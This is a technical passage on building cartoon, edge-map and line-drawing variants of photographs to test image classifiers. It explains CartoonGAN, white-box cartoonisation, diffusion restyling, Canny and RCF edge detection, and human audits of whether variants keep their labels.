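$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\log D(c)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\log\left(1-D(G(p))\right)\right].$$

Suppose a real cartoon scores 0.9 and a generated picture 0.2. The sum is then $\log 0.9+\log 0.8=-0.33$. If the generator improves until its picture scores 0.6, the sum falls to −1.02, and the next adjustment of the discriminator raises it again.

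For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives an image $x$ the score

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)},$$

where the two terms are the probabilities of $x$ among real and generated images. An image three times as probable among real cartoons scores 0.75. Once the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones, every image scores 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this point if the networks have unlimited capacity and the discriminator becomes optimal at every step. Real networks meet neither condition. If the generator trains for too long without updates to the discriminator, it may turn many different inputs into nearly the same image.

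### Why photographs and cartoons need not be paired

Training on matched pairs of photographs and cartoons would require artists to redraw thousands of photographs. The adversarial objective avoids this because photographs and cartoons appear in separate terms, so a model can train on any collection of photographs and any collection of cartoons. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, call this supervision at the level of sets.

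The drawback is that the objective doesn't tie a cartoon to its photograph. A generator that turned a photograph of a cat into a convincing cartoon of a house would score just as well. Unpaired methods therefore need a second loss to preserve the content. Zhu and colleagues train another generator, $F$, to turn the result back into the original image, and penalise the difference between $F(G(x))$ and $x$. Their system, CycleGAN, can still change labels, as in one of its best-known demonstrations, which turns horses into zebras, because a reversible change of class satisfies the loss.

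Chen and colleagues dropped the second generator because they had no need to turn cartoons back into photographs. They compared the cartoon with the photograph directly, using feature maps from a trained VGG network. This also made training faster. One pass through the training images took 1,518 seconds, compared with 2,292 for CycleGAN and 3,020 for a CycleGAN with an extra loss that helps preserve content.

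### CartoonGAN

CartoonGAN's generator shrinks the photograph to a quarter of its width and height while converting it into 256 feature maps. Eight residual blocks, groups of layers that add their output to their input, then process the maps, and further layers enlarge the result to the original size. The discriminator is much smaller and evaluates patches instead of the whole picture, because cartoon style shows in local features such as lines and shading. The discriminator probably does little to keep the whole scene coherent, so coherence depends mainly on the content loss.

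The full loss is the adversarial loss plus $\omega$ times the content loss, with $\omega=10$. The content loss is

$$L_{\text{con}}=\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\left\|\mathrm{VGG}(G(p))-\mathrm{VGG}(p)\right\|_1\right],$$

computed in a high layer called conv4_4. The subscript 1 means that the loss adds up absolute differences. One difference of 10 then costs as much as ten differences of 1, whereas squaring would make it cost ten times as much. Absolute differences therefore leave more room for large changes in a few places, such as a hard black line where the photograph has a soft shadow. A larger $\omega$ retains more of the photograph, including its texture.

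The adversarial loss needed a change too. Outlines take up so few pixels that a picture with the right shading and no clear lines could still get a high score. Chen and colleagues therefore made a second version of every training cartoon. They found its edges with a standard edge detector, widened them by a few pixels and blurred only those areas. The discriminator learns to treat these blurred cartoons, $e$, as fakes:

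$$L_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\log D(c)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{e}\left[\log(1-D(e))\right]+\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\log(1-D(G(p)))\right]$$

The middle term affects the generator only through the discriminator, because the generator does not appear in it. Once the discriminator gives low scores to pictures with cartoon colours but soft edges, the generator has to produce clear edges to get high scores.

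Chen and colleagues trained on 5,402 photographs from Flickr and 2,302 to 4,573 cartoon images per style, all at 256 by 256 pixels. Each style, such as Makoto Shinkai's or that of the film *Spirited Away*, has its own generator. Training begins with only the content loss, so that the generator can reproduce photographs before it learns a cartoon style. In their example pictures, the style was worse when they left out this first phase, the blurred cartoons or the absolute differences, but they give no measurements. The first phase may not matter for every network. In *Interactive Cartoonization with Controllable Perceptual Factors*, Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2022) found that their cartooniser, Cartooner, did about as well without it.

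The blurred cartoons only partly fixed the weak outlines. In *Learning to Incorporate Texture Saliency Adaptive Attention to Image Cartoonization*, Gao, Zhang and Tian (2022) still found CartoonGAN's edges indistinct, and argued that smooth shading dominates any loss computed over a whole image. They added a second discriminator that receives only the patches with the strongest edges, 32 from each batch of eight images.

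### White-box cartoonisation

In *Learning to Cartoonize Using White-Box Cartoon Representations*, Wang and Yu (2020) wanted more control over the result than CartoonGAN offers. After studying cartoons and consulting artists, they extracted three simplified versions of each image (surface, structure and texture) and used a separate loss for each.

The surface version keeps broad areas of colour. A guided filter extracts it from both the generated pictures and the real cartoons by smoothing small variations while preserving strong edges. A discriminator then compares the two sets without their fine detail.

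The structure version imitates the flat colour blocks of traditional animation. A segmentation algorithm divides the generated picture into regions of similar pixels, a second algorithm merges some of these regions, and each resulting region is filled with a single colour. Using the average colour of each region made the pictures dark and hazy, so Wang and Yu chose the colour by a rule that depends on how much the region's pixels vary. The structure loss is the difference in VGG features between the generated picture and this flattened copy. It uses no real cartoons, and the generator reduces it by producing pictures with flatter colour.

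The texture version keeps lines and fine detail but removes colour. Colour and brightness make cartoons easy to tell from photographs, so a discriminator that had access to them could ignore the lines. Wang and Yu convert each image to a single channel with partly random weights:

$$0.8\,Y+0.2\,(\beta_1R+\beta_2G+\beta_3B)$$

$R$, $G$ and $B$ are the colour channels, $Y$ is the ordinary greyscale image, and each $\beta$ is a random number between −1 and 1. A second discriminator compares the converted pictures with converted cartoons.

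The total loss also includes a content loss like CartoonGAN's and a term that penalises speckled noise. The default weights are 1 for surface, 10 for texture, 2,000 each for structure and content, and 10,000 for the noise term. The losses are on different scales, so a larger weight does not mean a term is more important. In Wang and Yu's examples, a higher texture weight preserves details such as grass and stones, a higher surface weight smooths clouds and mountains, and a higher structure weight reduces mountains to a few blocks of colour. Changing a weight requires retraining the network, but users can adjust sharpness after training by mixing the output with a filtered copy.

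Wang and Yu also tested how much the three versions resemble cartoons. They trained a classifier to tell photographs from cartoons, and it was right for 94.8% of unmodified images. Its accuracy fell to 83.8% on the texture versions, 82.0% on the surface versions and 63.4% on the structure versions. Flat colour blocks may therefore account for much of the difference between cartoons and photographs. But the classifier had not trained on simplified images, so some of the drop may be because they were unfamiliar.

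#### Are the cartoons different enough from photographs?

A cartoon can stay so close to its photograph that it makes an easy test. Wang and Yu measured Fréchet Inception distance, which compares two sets of images using the statistics of their features in a trained classifier. Their scenery cartoons were closer than CartoonGAN's four styles both to real cartoons (101 compared with 127 to 136) and to photographs (29 compared with 38 to 119). Wang and Yu take the closeness to photographs as evidence that the content was preserved. Since the measure relies on a classifier's features, it may also mean that other classifiers will recognise these cartoons fairly easily. CartoonGAN's *Paprika* style, at 119 from photographs, would probably be a harder test, though artefacts could account for part of that distance.

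People's ratings do not settle which cartooniser is best, because each research team found its own system best in a small study it had designed. In the white-box study, ten people gave the white-box pictures an average of 4.0 out of 5 for cartoon quality and CartoonGAN's 2.9. Ahn and colleagues retrained several systems on the same cartoons and asked 26 people to choose the best results. Their own system, Cartooner, got 57.5% of the votes, white-box 16.1% and CartoonGAN 8.9%.

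### What changes and what stays

A GAN cartooniser flattens colour, strengthens outlines and removes fine texture. A cat's fur may become two or three areas of orange with a dark line around them. The cat keeps its pose, place in the picture and body proportions, because the content loss compares features position by position. If the generator doubled the size of the eyes, the features around them would no longer match and the loss would rise.

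Illustrators often change proportions. *Unpaired Cartoon Image Synthesis via Gated Cycle Mapping* (2022) points out that models for cartoonising scenes sharpen edges and smooth surfaces but cannot produce the exaggerated faces of real cartoons. Caricature researchers treat exaggeration as a separate problem, which has its own shortage of data. *CariGANs* (2018) notes that most photographs and caricatures do not come in pairs.

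GAN variants, including those in ImageNet-Cartoon, therefore test only part of the shift from photographs to cartoons, much as AdaIN variants test only part of the shift to paintings. A classifier that copes with flat colour and missing fur could still misclassify a cat drawn with a huge head and stick legs.

### Comparison with AdaIN

AdaIN offers far more styles, while the cartoonisers are better at the simplification that makes a picture look like a cartoon.

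| | AdaIN | CartoonGAN | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Styles per trained network | Any style image | One | One |
| Control after training | Strength, colour, mixtures of styles, different styles by region | None built in | Sharpness |
| Time per 256-pixel image | 18 ms | 13.8 ms | 3.6 ms |
| Reported faults | Patterns in plain areas, lost detail | Distorted colours, indistinct edges | Weak effect on large photographs |

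Huang and Belongie took their measurements in a different year from Wang and Yu, so the times are only roughly comparable. White-box takes 3.6 milliseconds per photograph, so a million would take about an hour. It also runs well without a graphics card, taking 65 milliseconds per image compared with 1,948 for CartoonGAN.

In a test, the texture added by AdaIN's extra patterns could interfere with classification, while a cartooniser is more likely to remove features the classifier relies on. Both can also distort colour. Wang and Yu found that CartoonGAN distorted the colours of faces and ships and that CycleGAN darkened whole pictures. Cartooner, which has separate decoders for texture and colour, had less colour bleeding across outlines than the other systems in Ahn and colleagues' comparison.

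### Cartoons from diffusion models

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs in image generation. They learn to turn noise into an image by removing a little of the noise at a time, usually guided by a text prompt. *SDEdit* (2021) describes a simple way to edit an existing picture, which is to add noise to it and then have a diffusion model remove the noise. The denoising strength, a number from 0 to 1, sets the amount of noise added. With more noise, the result looks less like the original and more like the images the model has learned to make.

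It may be hard to find a strength that works for cartoons. Ahn and colleagues adapted the model Stable Diffusion to a cartoon style and used it with SDEdit. At a strength of 0.6, the output did not preserve the photograph's content. At 0.4, it had severe artefacts, perhaps because so little noise left too much of the photograph's fine detail in place. This evidence is limited to a few example pictures from the developers of a competing method, made with a model from 2022. It is still a good reason to try several strengths before restyling a whole collection.

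Later methods change the denoising process. In *Null-text Guidance in Diffusion Models is Secretly a Cartoon-style Creator*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2023) made cartoons with Stable Diffusion without further training. At each step the model estimates the noise twice, once with the text prompt and once with an empty one, and moves the image away from the second estimate. Zhao and colleagues produced the cartoons by computing the second estimate from a different image, either a noisier version of the current one or the clean photograph, which preserved more detail. They recommend values of 200 to 300 for the two settings that control the noisier version. Values around 100 gave too weak an effect, and values around 700 gave blurred or chaotic pictures.

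Another approach adds a network such as ControlNet, which steers the model with an edge map or other information about the photograph's layout. Song, Liu and Shou (2025) report in *OmniConsistency* that this preserves the overall arrangement but loses details in complex scenes and weakens the cartoon style. They trained their own method on photographs paired with versions restyled by GPT-4o, a commercial model. *An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities* (2025) had found, from example pictures, that GPT-4o preserved content better than two other commercial systems. Even so, Song and colleagues' annotators removed pictures with the wrong gender, age, skin tone, pose or layout. They kept 2,600 of more than 5,000 pairs, though some of the rejected pairs may have been usable, since the aim was a small set of very good pairs for each style.

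The problem persists in newer models. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TeleStyle*, still call changing style while preserving content a significant challenge. Semmo (2026), in *Local Content-Style Control for Diffusion-based Image Stylization*, explains that a diffusion model generates the whole image anew, so nothing fixes its structure to the photograph's pixels. His method lets users set how strongly to preserve content and apply style in each part of the picture. Very small objects remain hard to control because the model, like AdaIN, works on a grid with one position for every 8 by 8 pixels.

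This freedom is also an advantage, because it lets diffusion models exaggerate shapes. The styles in Song and colleagues' data include chibi, a Japanese style with large heads and small bodies. Such pictures cover some of the shift to cartoons that GAN variants miss, but their labels need closer checking.

### Making a set of cartoon variants

For a first test set, a GAN cartooniser is the safer choice because its content loss holds the object in place and the same photograph always gives the same cartoon. The work then goes in this order:

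1. **Choose a model trained on similar photographs.** White-box trained on faces and landscapes, while Cartooner trained on outdoor scenes. Chen and colleagues left faces to future work. None of the three trained on a collection as varied as ImageNet, so results for household objects or insects could be worse than the published examples.

2. **Fix the resolution.** Gao and colleagues found that CartoonGAN and white-box have a weaker effect on large photographs, so a set with mixed sizes would also have mixed degrees of restyling. Ahn and colleagues found that the size of the training cartoons matters too. Networks trained on cartoons 256, 416 and 800 pixels wide drew thin, medium and thick lines. A size close to the training resolution is a sensible start.

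3. **Fix the weights and settings.** Use one trained network for the whole set, and record its loss weights, its sharpness setting and any later colour adjustment. Gao and colleagues, for example, raise the saturation of their finished pictures by 40%. With a diffusion model, record the prompt, the denoising strength and the random seed as well.

4. **Render a trial batch.** Include photographs from every class, and add difficult cases on purpose, such as small animals, distant faces, and objects that are nearly the same colour as their background.

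5. **Compare each cartoon with its photograph.** Look for faces without eyes or a mouth, which matter most in classes such as dog breeds. Look for merged objects, such as a grey cat that has become part of a grey sofa. Then view the whole batch at thumbnail size, where a yellow or dark cast is easier to notice. If one of these faults keeps appearing, change the model or its settings and render the batch again before starting on the full collection, which will still need its own audit.

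## Turning photographs into edge maps and line drawings

Cartoons keep flat areas of colour. Edge maps and most line drawings remove even those, so a classifier has little left to use except contours. An edge map marks only where brightness or colour changes sharply, and a program can compute one from any photograph. A line drawing contains the lines that a person chose to draw, or that a network learned to imitate. The two may look alike for a white cup on a plain table, but they differ a lot for a cat in long grass.

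### The Canny detector

The classic way to make an edge map needs no training data. Canny (1986), in *A Computational Approach to Edge Detection*, designed a detector to miss few real edges and mark few false ones, to place each mark close to the true edge, and to mark each edge only once.

The detector first smooths the photograph, replacing each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve, and the averaging reduces noise such as camera grain. The second step measures how steeply brightness changes at each pixel of the smoothed image $S$:

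$$\text{edge strength}=\sqrt{\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial y}\right)^2}$$

The two slopes also give the direction of steepest change, which runs across the edge. The third step, thinning, keeps a pixel only if its edge strength is higher than that of both neighbours along this direction. Girod (2013), in the lecture slides *Canny Edge Detector*, simplifies the comparison by rounding the direction to horizontal, vertical or one of the two diagonals.

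Suppose a single row of pixels crosses from a dark cat to a bright wall. Without smoothing, the slope at each inner pixel is half the difference between its right and left neighbours. The third pixel has a left neighbour of 10 and a right neighbour of 200, so its slope is (200 − 10)/2 = 95.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 60 | 200 | 210 | 210 |
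| Slope | – | 25 | 95 | 75 | 5 | – |
| After thinning | – | 0 | 95 | 0 | 0 | – |

The fourth pixel also has a steep slope, but thinning removes it because its neighbour's slope is steeper. Thinning therefore reduces a gradual change several pixels wide to a line one pixel wide.

The last step decides which of the remaining pixels to draw. With a single threshold, an edge whose strength is close to that threshold breaks into dashes, because noise pushes about half of the edge's pixels below it. Canny therefore used two thresholds, with the high one two to three times the low one. Pixels above the high threshold always stay. Pixels between the two thresholds stay only if a chain of pixels above the low threshold connects them to a pixel above the high one. A contour can then fade for a stretch without breaking, while faint isolated specks disappear.

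### Why fur fills the picture with lines

A hair is a real change in brightness, so a working detector will mark it. Suppose a hair one pixel wide has a brightness of 140 and the fur around it 200. The slope is −30 just before the hair, 0 on the hair and 30 just after it. Thinning keeps both sides, so one hair becomes two lines.

Smoothing weakens the hair much more than the cat's outline. If each pixel becomes half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, the strength of the hair's edges falls from 30 to 15, while that of the outline in the table falls only from 95 to 72.5. What the final map shows then depends on the thresholds:

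| Thresholds (low, high) | Outline | Hair without smoothing | Hair after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 60 | Drawn | Drawn only where it connects to a strong edge | Not drawn |
| 4, 12 | Drawn | Drawn | Drawn |

At the lower thresholds, the edge map has separate lines for every hair on the cat and every blade of grass behind it, so the outline is one line among thousands. At the higher thresholds without smoothing, hairs that touch the outline remain, so the cat may have a fringe of short strokes along its back.

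Stronger smoothing only partly helps. Canny showed that making the filter four times as wide doubles the signal-to-noise ratio but halves the accuracy with which it places an edge. A wide filter also blends edges that are close together, so the eyes may disappear along with the fur. And if the outline of a grey cat on a grey sofa is fainter than the hairs on its back, no pair of thresholds can keep the outline while removing the hairs.

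### Edge detectors that learn from people

Telling an object's outline from a hair takes some knowledge of objects, which a network can learn from edges that people have marked. For BSDS500, a collection of 500 photographs, four to nine people marked the edges in each photograph. In *Richer Convolutional Features for Edge Detection*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2016) trained a detector called RCF on 300 of these photographs and some additional data.

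RCF builds on VGG16, a photograph classifier whose 13 convolutional layers form five stages. Small added layers turn the feature maps of each stage into a separate edge map, called a side output, and a final layer combines all five. The last layer of the first stage responds to patches 5 pixels wide, while the last layer of the fifth responds to patches 196 pixels wide. Early side outputs therefore show fine detail, and later ones show mainly the boundaries of large objects.

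The annotators did not always agree, and Liu and colleagues dealt with this in the loss. If $P_i$ is the predicted probability that pixel $i$ lies on an edge, and $y_i$ is the share of annotators who marked it, the loss for that pixel is

$$l_i=\begin{cases}-\alpha\log(1-P_i) & \text{if } y_i=0\\ 0 & \text{if } 0<y_i\le 0.5\\ -\beta\log P_i & \text{if } y_i>0.5\end{cases}$$

Training thus ignores any pixel that some annotators marked but most did not. Among the remaining pixels, the weight $\beta$ is the share that are not edges, and $\alpha$ is 1.1 times the share that are. If a tenth of these pixels are edges, each edge pixel has a weight of 0.9 and each non-edge pixel has a weight of 0.11. Without such weights, a network could get a low loss by predicting almost no edges.

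Liu and colleagues compared detectors on the other 200 photographs using the F-measure, which combines precision $p$ (the share of marked pixels that match people's edges) and recall $r$ (the share of people's edges that the detector finds) as $2pr/(p+r)$. Canny scored 0.611 and RCF 0.806 with one threshold for the whole set, while people scored 0.803. RCF's small lead over people probably means that it predicts the annotators' consensus well, which is a narrower skill than drawing.

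The same comparison gives a practical reason to prefer RCF for a large collection. When Liu and colleagues picked the best threshold for each photograph separately, Canny's score rose to 0.676, while RCF's rose less, to 0.823. Finding those thresholds required edges marked by people, which a new collection does not have. RCF is therefore safer, because it does nearly as well with one fixed threshold. It is also fast enough, since at 30 images per second it can process a million photographs in a little over nine hours.

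Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, provide a recipe for turning ImageNet photographs into edge maps, which they used as training images:

1. Run a version of RCF trained on BSDS500 and built on the classifier ResNet-101, which has four stages.
2. Take the side output of the second stage.
3. Set every value from 0 to 255 in this map to either 0 or 255, using a threshold of 128.
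4. Copy the single channel three times, because a classifier expects red, green and blue channels.

Mummadi and colleagues chose the second stage because its maps seemed to them to contain the essential details of shape. They judged this by eye, and a different stage could suit other classes better. The threshold also exaggerates small differences, since an edge with a value of 127 vanishes while one with 129 becomes as strong as the cat's outline. High values mark edges, so the lines are white on black unless someone inverts the map.

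What counts as an edge is partly a matter of definition, so what a learned detector marks also depends on the instructions given to annotators. For the Multicue dataset, people marked object boundaries and low-level edges as two separate tasks, and Liu and colleagues had to train a separate version of RCF for each.

### Learned line drawings

A network can also learn to make line drawings from examples. In *Learning to generate line drawings that convey geometry and semantics*, Chan, Durand and Isola (2022) trained a GAN on 10,000 photographs and collections of drawings, without pairing any photograph with a drawing of the same scene. Like CycleGAN, their system has a generator $G_A$ that turns a photograph $a$ into a drawing and a generator $G_B$ that turns a drawing $b$ into a photograph. Chan and colleagues added two losses that penalize drawings that fail to convey the scene's depth and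 meaning.

The geometry loss uses an existing network $F$ that estimates how far each part of a photograph is from the camera. A second network, $G_{\text{geom}}$, has to recover the same depths from the drawing:

$$L_{\text{geom}}=\left\|G_{\text{geom}}(I(G_A(a)))-F(a)\right\|$$

Here $I$ stands for the feature maps of a classifier trained on ImageNet. Chan and colleagues gave $G_{\text{geom}}$ these feature maps instead of the drawing's pixels because the generator might otherwise have learned to encode the depths in a pattern too faint for people to notice.

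For meaning, they used CLIP, the model that matches images with captions. CLIP turns any image into a list of numbers, and the loss is the distance between the numbers for the drawing and those for the photograph:

$$L_{\text{CLIP}}=\left\|\text{CLIP}(G_A(a))-\text{CLIP}(a)\right\|$$

The appearance loss is CycleGAN's round-trip penalty, applied in both directions:

$$L_{\text{cycle}}=\left\|G_B(G_A(a))-a\right\|+\left\|G_A(G_B(b))-b\right\|$$

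The adversarial loss gives the drawings their style. For a discriminator $D_B$, which learns to score real drawings near 0 and generated ones near 1, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{b}\left[D_B(b)^2\right]+\mathbb{E}_{a}\left[(1-D_B(G_A(a)))^2\right]$$

plus the same expression for photographs. The total is

$$L=10\,L_{\text{CLIP}}+10\,L_{\text{geom}}+L_{\text{GAN}}+0.1\,L_{\text{cycle}}.$$

Chan and colleagues tested which losses matter by training versions of their model that each lacked one loss, then asking people which drawing depicted the photograph better. For sparse contour drawings, people preferred the full method over the version without the depth loss in 92% of comparisons, and over the version without the CLIP loss in 99%. For a denser anime style, removing the depth loss made no clear difference (people preferred the full method in 48% of comparisons), perhaps because the many lines required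 by the CLIP loss already conveyed depth.

People marked 13.7% of the drawings as unrecognisable, compared with 26.7% for CycleGAN and 0.02% for the photographs. These were often complex scenes, so the share could be lower for photographs of single objects. Chan and colleagues also report trouble with some lighting and textures. The CLIP loss can make results so similar to the photograph that they become greyscale photographs.

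Using the drawings as test images may also favor CLIP. The generator was trained to make drawings that CLIP represents in the same way as the photographs, so CLIP may perform better on them than on other drawings of equal quality. The ImageNet features in the geometry loss could give ImageNet classifiers a similar but smaller advantage. Canny edge maps avoid this problem because Canny uses no trained network. A comparison that includes CLIP would benefit from at least one set of drawings made without it.

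### What people leave out and exaggerate

Careful artists draw many of their lines where a program finds edges. Cole, Golovinskiy and colleagues (2008) asked artists to draw three-dimensional computer models and found that 75% of the lines lay within a millimetre of another artist's line. Most lines followed the object's outer contours or strong changes in brightness. Only 14% fitted none of the local properties that the study considered.

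The agreement between edge maps and line drawings depends on the object being plain and evenly lit. Hertzmann (2021), in *The Role of Edges in Line Drawing Perception*, shows that edge detection produces a plausible drawing of a white sculpture lit from the viewer's position. If the sculpture has texture, shiny patches and cast shadows, the edge map contains many contours that people would not normally draw.

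A tracing experiment supports this for shadows. In *Line drawings as a tool to probe edge sensitivity in natural scenes*, Schmittwilken, Haverkamp and Maertens (2025) asked 20 people to trace all visible edges in 30 photographs. The instructions defined an edge as a sudden change in brightness, yet only a few people traced some of the strongest shadow edges. The participants also left out fine textures such as grass, but that is weaker evidence because they had been told to.

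Sketches made from memory or in a hurry differ much more from the photograph. *SketchyGAN* (2018), which introduced a system that turns sketches into photographs, lists differences that make sketches harder to work with than edge maps. Strokes do not line up exactly with the object's boundaries, sketches contain less detail and background, and they may include iconic features such as tiger stripes on a cat's face. According to *Deep Factorised Inverse-Sketching* (2018), the distortion of the contour is large and differs from person to person. People also add what the photograph lacks. *Synthesizing human-like sketches from natural images using a conditional convolutional decoder* (2020) gives the example of someone sketching a rabbit, who will almost certainly include long ears and a bushy tail even if the photograph barely shows them.

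Exaggeration can help a drawing give a more accurate impression of its subject. Hertzmann gives the example of a line along the side of a nose. Taken literally, the line shows a nose more pinched than the real one, but without it the nose would look flat. An edge map cannot reflect this kind of choice, because the choice depends on what the viewer will conclude from the line.

People leave out more detail when they have less time to sketch. For *SEVA*, Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 sketches of 128 kinds of object from more than 5,000 people, who drew from photographs with limits of 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds. Both people and image models gave the sparser sketches a wider variety of labels. A model's error on a four-second sketch may therefore be one that many people would also make.

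Hertzmann proposes that line drawings work because people perceive them as if they were realistic images of white surfaces lit from the viewer's position, where dark lines appear in the grooves and along the contours. If he is right, any system that understands photographs should also understand line drawings. But classifiers trained on photographs have generally done poorly on drawings, as Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022) note in *From photos to sketches*. This could be evidence against the theory, or a sign that the classifiers learned something narrower than an understanding of shape.

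### How ImageNet-Sketch was collected

ImageNet-Sketch is a set of black-and-white drawings that matches ImageNet's validation set in size and classes, with 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, restricted the results to black and white, and started with 100 images per class. They then removed by hand images that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. If a class had fewer than 50 images left, they added flipped and rotated copies to reach 50.

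Like the images in ImageNet-R, these drawings have no source photographs, so they may differ from edge maps in pose and background as well as in style. The set therefore measures whether a classifier can recognise objects as people draw them, including when they leave parts out. Among one classifier's errors, Wang and colleagues found three drawings of keyboards labelled as crossword puzzles, and two of those drawings left out keys that an edge detector would have kept.

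The search put no limits on line width, shading or the artist's skill, so these vary from drawing to drawing. In classes filled with copies, 50 images contain less evidence than 50 separate drawings would, and a rotated copy has an unusual orientation as well as a different style. Keeping all 1,000 classes makes scores easy to compare with those on ordinary ImageNet, but it also keeps overlapping classes such as tabby and tiger cat.

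A classifier that does well on edge maps but badly on ImageNet-Sketch can probably use contours but has trouble with the way people simplify and distort them. If it does badly on both, the lack of colour and texture may be enough to explain the failure.

### Settings that can change a score

Making an edge map or line drawing involves choosing a detector, thresholds and a line width, and deciding whether to draw black on white or white on black and whether to include shading. Each choice can change a classifier's accuracy even though the object stays the same.

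The detector and its thresholds determine how many lines appear besides the outline. A classifier could score badly on Canny maps because they include edges from fur and foliage, and much better on RCF maps of the same photographs. Very high thresholds can remove useful lines too, and a cat without its ears and whiskers may be unrecognisable to people as well. Animals and plants have more texture than cups and cars, so one fixed setting can also make some classes harder than others for reasons unrelated to their shapes.

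Line width matters because classifiers usually take small images, often 224 by 224 pixels. Suppose a program shrinks a 512-pixel-wide edge map to 224 pixels by averaging. A black line one pixel wide then covers at most 44% of a new pixel, so its brightness rises from 0 to at least 143, a medium grey. If the program then applies a threshold of 128, the line turns white and disappears. Lines three pixels wide would survive. Resizing the photograph before detecting edges is safer. Even then, Canny's thinning leaves lines one pixel wide, while the RCF recipe has no thinning step and probably gives thicker ones, so comparing the two detectors also compares line widths.

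Reversing black and white leaves every contour in place, but it can lower a classifier's accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that classified about 92% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 correctly. Its accuracy was 87.7% on greyscale versions and 62.8% on colour negatives. Negatives also have strange colours, and the test used photographs, so the effect on edge maps could be much larger or smaller. Even so, if accuracy differs between white-on-black RCF maps and black-on-white sketches, drawing style may not explain the whole difference. Black on white is the better default for a test set because most drawings on paper look like that.

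Shading restores some of the information lost when a photograph is reduced to lines. It can show that a ball is round, but it can also bring back the texture of fur, and a heavily shaded drawing approaches a greyscale photograph. Wang and colleagues found only a small drop in performance on greyscale images, which suggests that such a drawing would be easy for a model to recognise. This matters particularly for learned line drawings, because the CLIP loss encourages shading.

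A small trial can show how much these settings matter before anyone restyles a whole collection. Two thresholds, two line widths and both polarities give eight versions of each photograph, or 8,000 images for a sample of 1,000. If accuracy varies more across these versions than across the classifiers being compared, a ranking based on one version would be unreliable.

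## Checking that the variants are fair test images

A restyling program produces a picture for every photograph, including those it ruins. A classifier may get a variant wrong because of the new style, because people can no longer recognise the object either, or because the program added a fault unrelated to the style. Checking a sample of the variants before the test can separate these causes.

### Can people still name the object?

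Whether a restyled image keeps its label depends on what people would call the object, so people have to check. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) reports that only a few studies of programs that generate test images had assessed whether the images were valid. Geirhos and colleagues noted that a substantial fraction of the cue-conflict images in their influential test set seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

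In a blind audit, people name the object in each of a random sample of variants without knowing the intended label or having seen the original photographs. An audit can largely copy the experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025), in which twenty people chose among 16 everyday classes or clicked "not clear". Each person saw only one version of any image, so nobody could recognise a distorted cat by remembering the clean photograph. The buttons showed class names because Burgert and colleagues suspected that the icons in an earlier experiment by Geirhos and colleagues had nudged people towards answers based on shape.

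An audit should give people more time than the 200 milliseconds for which Burgert and colleagues showed each image. They chose that duration to make the comparison with networks fairer, whereas an audit is meant to check whether the label survives at all. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, allowed 2.5 seconds, which is closer to what an audit needs.

It also helps to count "not clear" answers separately from wrong ones. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) measures validity and label preservation separately, with several independent assessors for each image. An image is invalid if the cat has been smeared into brown strokes, but valid with the wrong label if the cat now looks like a fox. Smearing is a reason to use weaker restyling, while confusion between similar animals may only require broader classes.

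Suppose the people in an audit cannot recognise 16 of 200 variants, or 8%. Another sample of 200 would give a slightly different figure, so the result needs an interval. For a share $\hat p$ in a sample of $n$ images, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 5.0% to 12.6%. In a test set of 50,000 variants, between 2,500 and 6,300 would then be unrecognisable. This matters for the scores too. If a classifier gets 70% of all the variants right and none of the unrecognisable 8%, its accuracy on the fair images is 70/92, or 76%.

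Some of the 8% may have nothing to do with restyling. In the experiment by Burgert and colleagues, people named only 96.9% of the unaltered photographs correctly. Mixing some unaltered photographs of other subjects into the audit shows how often people fail without restyling.

A particular style or class can also be bad even when the overall rate is low. Mussard and colleagues checked 200 style images by applying each to 20 photographs, and rejected a style image if any result was unrecognisable. A style image that ruins 5% of photographs would still pass this check 36% of the time, since $0.95^{20}=0.36$, so a style used for thousands of variants needs to be checked on more than 20 photographs.

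Asking people to pick from a list of names is impractical with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Dünkel and colleagues instead showed the class name and asked two people per image to choose "class", "partly class" or "not class". A ladybird with the right shape but no black dots was "partly class". An image failed if either person chose "not class". The name gives annotators a hint, and they often saw several versions of the same image in a row, so this method probably misses some bad variants that a blind audit would catch.

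Automatic judges of restyled pictures are no substitute, because they usually also reward good style. *StyleJudge* (2026), an automatic evaluator of style transfer, told its human raters to score on style alone once the rendering and content were almost good. A high score from such a judge may therefore be weak evidence that a tabby still looks like a tabby.

### How much shape and texture remain?

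In a test of texture, the variants should change the texture and leave the shape alone. Burgert and colleagues measured both with four simple formulas that compare greyscale copies of a photograph $x$ and its altered version $\hat x$.

Two of the formulas measure texture. Local variance uses $V$, the average variance of brightness within small windows 11 pixels wide. High-frequency energy uses $E$, the share of the image's energy in fine detail, which a Fourier transform separates from the coarse pattern:

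$$\text{LV}=\min\left(1,\frac{V(\hat x)}{V(x)}\right),\qquad \text{HFE}=\min\left(1,\frac{E(\hat x)}{E(x)}\right)$$

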